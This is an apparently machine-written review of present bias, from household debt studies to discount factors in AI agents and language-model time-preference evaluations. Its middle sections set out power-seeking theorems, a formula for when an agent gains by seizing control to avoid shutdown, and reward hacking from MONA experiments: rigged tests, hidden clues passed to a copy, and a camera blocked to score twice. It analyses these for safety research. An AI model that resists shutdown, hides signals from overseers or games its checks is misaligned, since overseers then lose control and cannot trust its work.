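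Kuchler and Pagel measured impatience by how much more each user spent on restaurants, entertainment, groceries and gas in the week after payday. The average increase was 6.1 percent. They left out pay cycles in which a user could not have afforded to spend as much the week before, so that a lack of cash or credit would not count as impatience.

In the beta-delta model, having more money makes a sophisticated person act more patiently, but not a naive one, who doesn't expect to be present-biased in the future. Kuchler and Pagel therefore classified users as sophisticated if their extra spending after payday shrank when they had more money available. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they used changes in available money that came from regular bills such as rent. About half the users were sophisticated by this test.

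Sophisticated users followed their plans much more closely. Over 90 days, each extra dollar of planned repayment was associated with 55 cents more actual repayment among sophisticated users and 18 cents more among naive ones. The two groups had similar incomes, debts and plans. Among sophisticated users, the less impatient also repaid more. Moving from the 75th to the 25th percentile of impatience was associated with an extra $623 of repayment, which is close to the average user's total repayment.

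This is the most direct evidence that present bias keeps people in debt. Lost income or too much optimism could explain a missed target, and a habit of eating out on payday could explain the spending pattern, but none of these easily explains why the spending pattern predicts who will keep to the plan. Forgetfulness is also less plausible here than for pensions, since the website sent users payment reminders.

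In Kuchler and Pagel's simulations, naive people with a lower β fall further short of their plans, but in the data impatience did not clearly reduce repayment among naive users. The test for sophistication may also pick up temptation, because people who face temptation also act more patiently when they have more cash. Everyone in the sample had signed up for help with debt and stayed with the service for at least six months, so the results show how present bias can keep such people from repaying, but not how common the problem is among other households.

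## Discounting and short horizons in AI agents: what theory predicts

Present bias lowers household wealth. Some AI agents also discount the future heavily or look only a short way ahead, so by analogy they should gather too few resources. These might be money, computing power, access to other systems or supplies in a game.

The household evidence supports present bias fairly well, at least as an explanation of card debt. The comparison with AI agents is weaker, because most agents that discount heavily are like a consistently impatient person, who saves little but keeps to her plans. For an agent, doing too little for the future can also mean either less than its own long-run preferences would choose or less than its designers want.

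### Reward, γ and the effective horizon

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of steps and receives a number, called a reward, at each one. Training adjusts the agent towards actions that bring more reward. Designers usually aim for the largest value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This is exponential discounting, with rewards in place of utility.

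The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is the agent's effective horizon. It is 10 steps if γ is 0.9 and 100 steps if γ is 0.99. In both cases, rewards beyond the horizon still carry just over a third of the total weight.

Designers often discount for technical reasons. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), discounting makes learning more stable by reducing the random variation that distant rewards add to training. A low discount factor (γ) is therefore weak evidence that the designers care little about later rewards.

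A γ close to 1 can still mean a short horizon in clock time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's account of training agents to play a team video game, multiplies the effective horizon in steps by the length of a step. Each step lasted 0.133 seconds, so a γ of about 0.9993 gave a horizon of three minutes. A reward an hour away had a weight of a few billionths. An agent that acts once a day has a horizon of about ten days even with a γ of 0.9.

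### Four kinds of short-sightedness

An agent can neglect the future in several ways:

- **Low constant γ.** The weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on, and fall quickly.
- **Fixed deadline.** The agent counts all rewards up to a certain date equally and ignores everything after it.
- **Moving horizon.** The agent counts the next few steps equally and ignores everything after them. The horizon moves forward as the agent does.
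- **Beta-delta weights.** The weights are 1, βδ, βδ² and so on.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that an agent will keep to its plans if and only if it always gives the remaining steps the same weights relative to one another. An agent with a constant discount factor γ does this because each step that passes multiplies all the remaining weights by 1/γ. An agent with a fixed deadline also does this because its weights never change.

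When an agent's planning horizon moves forward with time, a step beyond the horizon counts for nothing until the horizon reaches it, and then counts in full. Beta-delta weights also change over time, because β stops applying to a step once it arrives. Both kinds of agent can therefore be time-inconsistent.

To see how the agents differ, suppose each divides 300 units over three periods without earning interest, and its reward in each period is the logarithm of what it spends.

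| Agent | Plan made in period 1 | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Constant γ of 0.5 | 171, 86, 43 | 171, 86, 43 |
| Fixed deadline after period 2 | 150, 150, 0 | 150, 150, 0 |
| Moving horizon of two periods | 150, 150, 0 | 150, 75, 75 |
| Naive beta-delta (β = 0.5, δ = 1) | 150, 75, 75 | 150, 100, 50 |

In period 1, the agent with the moving horizon ignores period 3 and plans to spend everything by the end of period 2. In period 2, its horizon includes period 3, so it divides its remaining 150 units equally between periods 2 and 3. It saves 75 units that it had planned to spend, which is the reverse of present bias.

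This agent still spends quickly if it lives for many periods. With a moving horizon of 10 steps, it spends a tenth of its remaining wealth at each step, and so does an exponential agent with a γ of 0.9 and no end date. As with people, we cannot tell from wealth alone which agent breaks its plans.

A moving horizon can also make an agent wait too long. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that considers only the current step and the next one always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 collects it at the third step.

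Many game-playing programs have a moving horizon because they search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter suspect that this rarely causes serious problems, since few games reward endless waiting.

Present bias is unusual in AI agents because designers have to build it in deliberately. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues built an agent with the closely related hyperbolic weights in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that "using hyperbolic discounting" can mean several things, because such an agent's preferences at different times conflict. For example, the designer has to decide whether the agent is naive or sophisticated.

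### When gathering resources pays

Suppose an agent can give up 10 units of reward now to build a tool that brings 1 extra unit at every later step. The later rewards are worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ)

so the tool is worth building only if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909. An agent with a γ of 0.9 values the tool at 9 units and refuses. An agent with a γ of 0.99 values it at 99 and builds it at once.

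A naive beta-delta agent with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.99 would never build the tool either, because it would keep postponing the job, like the naive worker who never enrols in a pension.

Neither the agent with a γ of 0.9 nor the beta-delta agent gets the tool, but only the beta-delta agent undersaves, because building the tool would be a net gain of 89 units under its long-run preferences. The agent with a γ of 0.9 never preferred to build the tool or planned to.

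An agent can maximize its discounted reward and still collect less total reward than its designer wanted. Suppose she wants as much total reward as possible over 1,000 steps and chose a γ of 0.9 only to make training stable. The agent will give up 999 units of later reward to keep 10 now.

An agent that discounts heavily can still accumulate resources if they grow quickly enough. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive one rule for problems in economics, biology and reinforcement learning: an agent should keep waiting or investing as long as the reward from doing so grows faster than the agent discounts it. For an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the reward must grow by more than 11.1 percent per step.

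Suppose such an agent earns 12 percent a step on the resources it invests, and its reward is again the logarithm of what it spends. It spends a tenth of its resources at each step and invests the rest, so its resources are multiplied by 0.9 × 1.12, or 1.008, each step. After 1,000 steps, it has nearly 2,900 times what it started with, although its effective horizon is only 10 steps. If it earned 5 percent a step instead, its resources would shrink by 5.5 percent a step.

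Fast decisions can have a similar effect. An agent that halves the value of a reward for every hour of delay would be extremely impatient by human standards. If it acts once a second, though, its γ is about 0.9998 per step and its effective horizon is about 5,200 steps, so it would build the tool, which makes up for the effort of building it in 10 seconds. If it acted once an hour, its γ would be 0.5 and it would not build the tool.

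An agent that discounts heavily by human standards may therefore accumulate a great deal if it acts quickly and the returns also come quickly. It would still reject investments that take months to pay off, such as building a data centre.

### Power-seeking theorems and γ

Resources are useful for many goals, so a wide range of agents might want them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into theorems. It defines a state's power as the best discounted reward an agent could expect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions and adjusted for scale. A state with more options tends to have more power.

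Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for any discount factor γ. If one action allows all the futures that another does, up to a relabelling of the states, plus some others, it tends to be optimal for more reward functions. But real environments rarely have the exact symmetry that these results require. The results for γ = 1, where the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, require much less symmetry. Such agents tend to avoid being shut down, because shutdown leaves them in a single state forever.

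Suppose an agent must either shut down or walk along a corridor to nine rooms, where it can stay in any room it chooses. Every place, including the shutdown state, has a reward per step drawn at random between 0 and 1. How often the corridor is the better choice depends on γ, as the table shows.

| γ | Corridor one step long | Corridor ten steps long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% |
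| 0.9 | 86% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 86% |

With a discount factor (γ) of 0, the agent compares only the immediate rewards of its options, so the rooms don't affect its choice. With a γ of 0.5, the rooms matter if they are one step away but hardly matter if they are ten steps away. Short-sighted agents may therefore still seek power that they can use soon. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also raises this possibility.

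Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with a γ near 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that their theorems do not establish this. An agent might value keeping its options open without wanting to accumulate as many resources as possible.

Thorstad also questions counting reward functions. If shutdown led to a large enough network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, the same theorems would imply that most reward functions favour shutdown. If one replies that an agent would see all these states as much alike, then the number of states reachable by avoiding shutdown is also weak evidence of what the agent will do.

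*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for many goals but proves that this often doesn't predict which option an agent will choose. That fact is more useful for prediction when an agent could gain nearly absolute power.

Specific assumptions about costs and risks give clearer predictions. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an agent that earns a reward R at each step and has a probability p of being shut down at each step. It can pay a one-off cost C, and give up one step's reward, to remove the risk of shutdown for good. It gains by doing so if

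C < γR/(1−γ) − R/(1 − γ(1−p))

Suppose R is 1 and p is 1 percent. An agent with a γ of 0.99 would take control if C were no more than about 49. An agent with a γ of 0.9 would not take control even if C were zero, because it would lose more by giving up one step's reward than it would gain from control. But if p rose to 10 percent, the agent with a γ of 0.9 would accept a C of up to 3.7. A low γ makes an agent less willing to protect itself against remote threats, but does much less to stop it from acting against immediate ones.

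The model may overstate the appeal of taking control because it assumes every attempt succeeds. It also applies only to agents that place no value on human control.

### The discount used in training and the model that results

The theorems of Turner and colleagues describe agents that choose the best possible action for a given reward function and γ, which a trained model may not do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including some that are far from optimal. It does not establish what goals a model learns or how much weight it gives later outcomes.

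In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) distinguish the reward used in training from the goal an agent learns. If an agent always finds a coin at the end of a game level, it may learn to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level. Both goals fit its behavior in training. They assume that the agent learns one such goal at random and then faces a choice about shutdown in an entirely new situation.

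In this setting, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals. Here n is the number of states that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and for which those visits are together worth more than one immediate visit after discounting. If the agent can stay in a state after arriving, a state ten steps away counts towards n only if γ is above about 0.82, and a state 100 steps away counts only if γ is above about 0.97. A higher γ therefore makes shutdown avoidance more common.

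The proof uses the same γ in training and afterwards, but training only makes some behaviour more likely and does not necessarily give a model a preference that matches γ. A language model trained to predict the next word can still write coherent paragraphs, and it may learn from human writing how people save and plan for the future. A low γ during later training does not erase this knowledge.

The length of the training examples is also a poor guide to how far ahead a model can act. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), OpenAI's Dota 2 agents could play for an hour, although training traced the effects of their decisions back through only 2.1 seconds at a time. Their discount factor γ was about 0.99984, so training still gave weight to rewards many minutes away.

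Conversely, a model trained with a high γ may fail to gather useful resources because it never learned how. Designers therefore have to test a model's behavior, because they cannot infer its patience from γ alone.

### Myopic training as a safety measure

Short-sightedness can be useful to designers who worry that an agent will pursue harmful long-term plans. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training in which each action earns credit only for its immediate reward, as if γ were 0. This approach, which they call myopic optimization, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

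An agent trained only on immediate rewards would not build the tool that reduces its reward by 10 units now and adds 1 unit at every later step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a reward for approval, based on how useful an overseer expects the action to be in the future. If approval for building the tool adds 12 units, the agent builds it. Training then encourages the agent to gather resources for later only when the overseer can see why they would be useful.

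Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, so it scored well with bad code. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.
- **Assessing loans.** A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that knowing the nationality would improve its score. Ordinary training taught the model to hide clues to nationality in the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively. MONA did not.
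- **Pushing blocks.** An agent in a simple grid world earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and the task ended when a camera saw the block go in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one block so that it could score twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, as intended.

In Farquhar and colleagues' grid world, longer horizons made reward hacking more likely. But when the overseer's predictions were poor, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task. A designer therefore has to choose a horizon that is long enough for useful work but too short for the harmful plan, which may be difficult if both take about the same number of steps.

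Approval also must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The agent learned to pass hidden clues to the copy, and the reward hacking returned.

An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a good long-term strategy from its results if the overseer does not recognise the strategy as good. MONA also does not prevent harm that takes only one step. An agent could still seize a resource that brings an immediate reward, or mislead the overseer to win approval. Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA removes only one incentive for long-term reward hacking, and that a model may still do it because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

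## What has been observed of AI agents' patience and saving

Researchers have mostly measured AI agents' patience by asking language models to choose between payments. They have studied saving separately, in simulated households and businesses. Recent large models show almost no present bias over money, and agents that manage resources badly usually do so for reasons other than discounting.

### Choices between payments

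*EconEvals* (2025) covers 16 language models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The experimenters asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. They found the yearly interest rate that best fit each model's choices at each delay.

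An exponential discounter applies the same discount rate at every delay. With a β below 1, the rate is highest at one month, because the one-off discount is spread over the shortest time. The last column of the table gives the β that, together with a constant δ, reproduces the one-month and five-year rates.

| Model | 1 month | 1 year | 5 years | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.99 |
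| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 1.00 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 1.00 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.99 |

The implied β of all 16 models is between 0.99 and 1.00. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's discount rate at one month is 25 percent a year, which looks impatient but comes to only about $2 on $100 over the month. A model with a β of 0.9 would have refused every one-month offer, since the highest was $105. Gemini accepted the $105 in 19 of 20 trials. In the other trial it mentioned the risk of not being paid and the trouble of keeping track of a $5 gain, both of which would also matter to an exponential discounter.

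These results are weak evidence of how a model would treat its own resources. Money is a poor measure of present bias even in people, and a language model doesn't get to spend the $100. GPT-5's discount rate stays close to 5 percent at every delay, as a financial adviser's would if they compared each offer with market interest rates, so its answers may simply reflect typical interest rates.

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, fitted β and δ directly. They asked seven models, 100 times each, how much money in one year would be as good as $100 now, and how much in ten years. The median answers were $105 and $259. For someone who gave both answers,

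100 = βδ × 105 and 100 = βδ¹⁰ × 259

so δ is 0.90 and β is 1.05. This is slightly the reverse of present bias, because the models wanted 5 percent for the first year but the equivalent of 10 percent a year over ten years. When Erdem and Ashok pooled the models with survey respondents from 53 countries, the medians were $200 and $1,000, which imply a β of 0.60 and a δ of 0.84.

Erdem and Ashok also report a δ above 1 for four of the models, which doesn't fit their data. Their formula implies that those models would require less money for waiting ten years than for waiting one. But every model's median answer was at most $110 for one year and at least $150 for ten.

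*Utility Engineering* (2025) gives more support to human-like discounting. It finds that a hyperbola fits GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve does not, and that the hyperbola fits better in larger models. GPT-4o's discount rates in *EconEvals* follow a similar pattern, falling from about 13 percent at one month to 6 percent at longer delays. However, Enke and colleagues found that people produce hyperbolic curves even in problems that involve no waiting, so the pattern may reflect calculation errors. The newer GPT-5 has discount rates that are nearly the same at every delay.

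Early models looked far more impatient. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated yearly discount rates of about 170 to 220 percent for GPT, which makes a dollar in a year worth 31 to 37 cents today. The rate also depended on the language of the question. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. The studies used different questions, so they don't measure the change precisely. It is unclear whether further training will remove the remaining human-like biases.

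### Are these preferences stable?

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, in detail. They gave it a 27-question survey designed for people and fitted a hyperbola, in which a payment t days away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). For people, k is about 0.013, so $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today. For the language models, k was below 0.005, so the same payment was worth at least $87. This hyperbola has one parameter, so the result can't separate β from δ.

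The model's apparent patience in surveys may not mean much, because in a simple test of planning it often chose a payment that would arrive too late to be useful. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline between one and five years away. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options.

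Of the 30 models given this test, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose sensibly in 95 to 100 percent of cases. The smaller Claude models did so by following a simple rule that stopped working at longer deadlines.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found another oddity in a related model, Qwen3-4B, when it reasoned before answering. The model required less extra money for waiting as the delay grew, which no ordinary form of discounting can explain. The larger Qwen3-8B required more money for longer delays, as people do. Results for small models therefore may not carry over even to a slightly larger model of the same family.

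### How far prompts move the answers

*EconEvals* gave the user 36 different names and found no significant effect on the interest rate implied by the models' choices. When the prompt instead specified an interest rate between 1 and 20 percent, the models made the right choice 94 to 100 percent of the time. A model's default patience may therefore have little influence once its user states a preference.

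Vaguer instructions can also increase patience. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, compared prompts that encouraged a focus on the future with ones that encouraged a focus on the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments under the future-oriented prompts. They adjusted their choices only partly to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for.

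Assigning a model a character has much larger effects. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. It reports 19,200 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Every simulated minute, for about 20 minutes, the model chose between eating for a reward of 1 and waiting for a reward of 2 at the end.

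In about 76 percent of Manakina and colleagues' runs, the model waited to the end without eating. The odds of eating in any given minute were 66 times as high when the prompt described the model as a child rather than an adult, and a described craving for sweets also raised them greatly. When the researchers removed both the age and the craving from the prompt, the model waited in nearly every run, so much of the impatience came from the model playing the role it was given.

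Half of the runs that ate did so at the first decision, which fits either impatience or present bias. Neither easily explains the 12 percent of all runs that ate later, since the larger reward gets closer every minute. Random variation in the model's answers is enough to explain them. If each waiting run has a 0.75 percent chance of eating each minute, about 12 percent of all runs will eat after the first decision.

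Researchers can also change a model's patience by altering its internal computations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that affect its choices between the near and distant future. One of their methods takes internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) from a run on one prompt, copies them into a run on another, and checks whether the choice changes. Several methods pointed to the middle and later layers.

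The researchers then added a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations while it was answering. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Reversing the pattern made short-term answers more likely, and strengthening it eventually made the text worse. The experiment shows that a pattern in the activations influences the model's stated preference, but not that the same pattern would govern how an agent spends money.

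### Agents that learn to save

Reinforcement learning agents can learn to save well given enough experience. *Learning from zero* (2021), by Shi, describes an early example of an agent that learns how much to save without first knowing how its economy works. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Shi's agent eventually converges to the optimal saving rule.

Agents that have not finished learning can save too little or too much, even without a low discount factor. *An Economy of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some saved nothing and others saved far too much. An agent that saves nothing can get stuck, because learning stops at the limits of what it is allowed to do. Over-saving can persist because mistakes reduce utility only slightly when consumption is high, so the agent learns slowly from them.

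Learning can produce a high marginal propensity to consume (MPC), a well-known sign of present bias, without present bias. In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025), Kaplowitz starts households at the optimal saving rule and lets them revise it as they experience employment and unemployment. They end up with higher MPCs but lower average consumption. Present bias also raises the MPC, but in Maxted's model it makes people spend more at every level of wealth. A high MPC in an AI agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent is present-biased.

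Dwarakanath, Dong and Vyetrenko (2024), in *Tax Credits and Household Behavior*, come closest to testing whether heavier discounting makes agents save less. They trained three simulated households with discount factors (γ) of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9 per quarter, or about 0.96, 0.81 and 0.66 per year. The households chose how much to work and spend over ten years, in an economy where the firm and the central bank were also learning.

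The researchers then ran the trained agents 1,000 times. With quarterly tax credits, households with a lower γ saved less and spent more. With one credit a year, the household with a γ of 0.99 again saved the most, but the other two saved similar amounts. This most patient household was also the only one whose spending jumped when the first yearly credit arrived, whereas present bias makes households spend more of a windfall.

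Several features of the design limit what the savings result can show:

- **Savings were rewarding in themselves.** The reward in each quarter included a term for the household's savings. Even a household with a γ of 0 would have had a reason to save, so the experiment may understate the effect of γ.
- **There was no optimal benchmark.** A household with a γ of 0.9 should save less than one with a γ of 0.99. Without the best saving rule for each γ, we can't tell whether either household saved too little by its own standard.
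- **All three households discounted exponentially.** Dwarakanath and colleagues chose this form because it suits standard learning algorithms. Their result therefore concerns impatience and not present bias.

### Language models that manage money

In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate household decisions, using people's answers to financial surveys. For 1,060 real households, their 9-billion-parameter model predicted yearly spending with an average error 3.4 percent smaller than that of a fully rational benchmark. But its average prediction was 19.7 percent below what the households actually spent. A household that followed the model would therefore have saved more than real households did, even though the model had learned from human answers.

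Business simulations give a language model more freedom. *AutoVend* (2026) describes several, including Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a single vending machine, and Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year. *CEO-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 started Vending-Bench 2 with $500 and finished with an average of about $5,700 over five runs. In the CEO-Bench simulation, the model started with $1 million. In its best run, it put much of that money into growth and product development early on and reached $12.6 million. This shows that the model can give up cash now for a return much later, though one good run doesn't show how it usually behaves.

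Other agents ran out of cash. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run online shops for a simulated year and have to pay for stock weeks before they receive the revenue. A run ends in bankruptcy if the bank account is overdrawn on ten mornings in a row, which happened in ten of the 90 runs. Two of these, both with GPT-5.5, failed on day 17 before receiving any revenue, so they must have been overdrawn since about day 8.

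Poor cash management explains part of this better than impatience does. The agents were overdrawn on 177 mornings in total, and on 66 of those they had enough money in a separate wallet to cover the shortfall. They also had no tool that showed how many mornings in a row they had been overdrawn.

The comparison with household undersaving is also weak here because a shop agent has nothing to consume. A household that runs out of cash has usually spent it on things it wanted now, while an agent that runs short after buying too much stock has put too much into future sales. A low cash balance is not always a mistake. *E-Commerce Bench* finds that a large cash buffer helps an agent survive but limits its growth, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most even though it had the largest fall in assets.

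The payment experiments cover models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the business simulations cover newer ones. GPT-6 models are already in use, so the measurements of time preference are at least a generation old.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies β or shows how far an agent's savings fall short of the optimum for its own discounting. An experiment that did both would reward agents only for what they spend, give them uncertain incomes, and let them borrow at a cost. Researchers would train some agents with a γ of, say, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and others with the same δ but a β of 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

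A test of an AI agent's patience would need a saving problem simple enough to solve exactly. *Solving Heterogeneous General Equilibrium Economic Models with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses one in which a household knows that its wages will fall. With logarithmic utility and no interest, the household's spending in each period should equal its discount factor times its spending in the previous period, and any departure from this path is a failure of learning.

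A benchmark of this kind separates poor learning from present bias. In the two-year example of a household with an uncertain income, the best amount to save was about $4,500 with a β of 1 and $2,800 with a β of 0.9. If an agent trained with a β of 0.9 saved only $2,000, present bias would account for $1,700 of the shortfall and poor learning for the other $800. To distinguish present bias from ordinary impatience, the experiment would also need at least three periods and a record of what the agent planned to spend in each.

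Researchers can't set β directly in a trained language model, but they could have it run the same business under different prompts, varying how long the business will last or how heavily its owner discounts later profits. They would then record the business's cash, stock and equipment over time.

Researchers could also apply the internal change that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found while the model runs the business. If the change makes the model choose later payments but doesn't affect what it accumulates, questions about payments are a poor guide to how an agent will handle resources.
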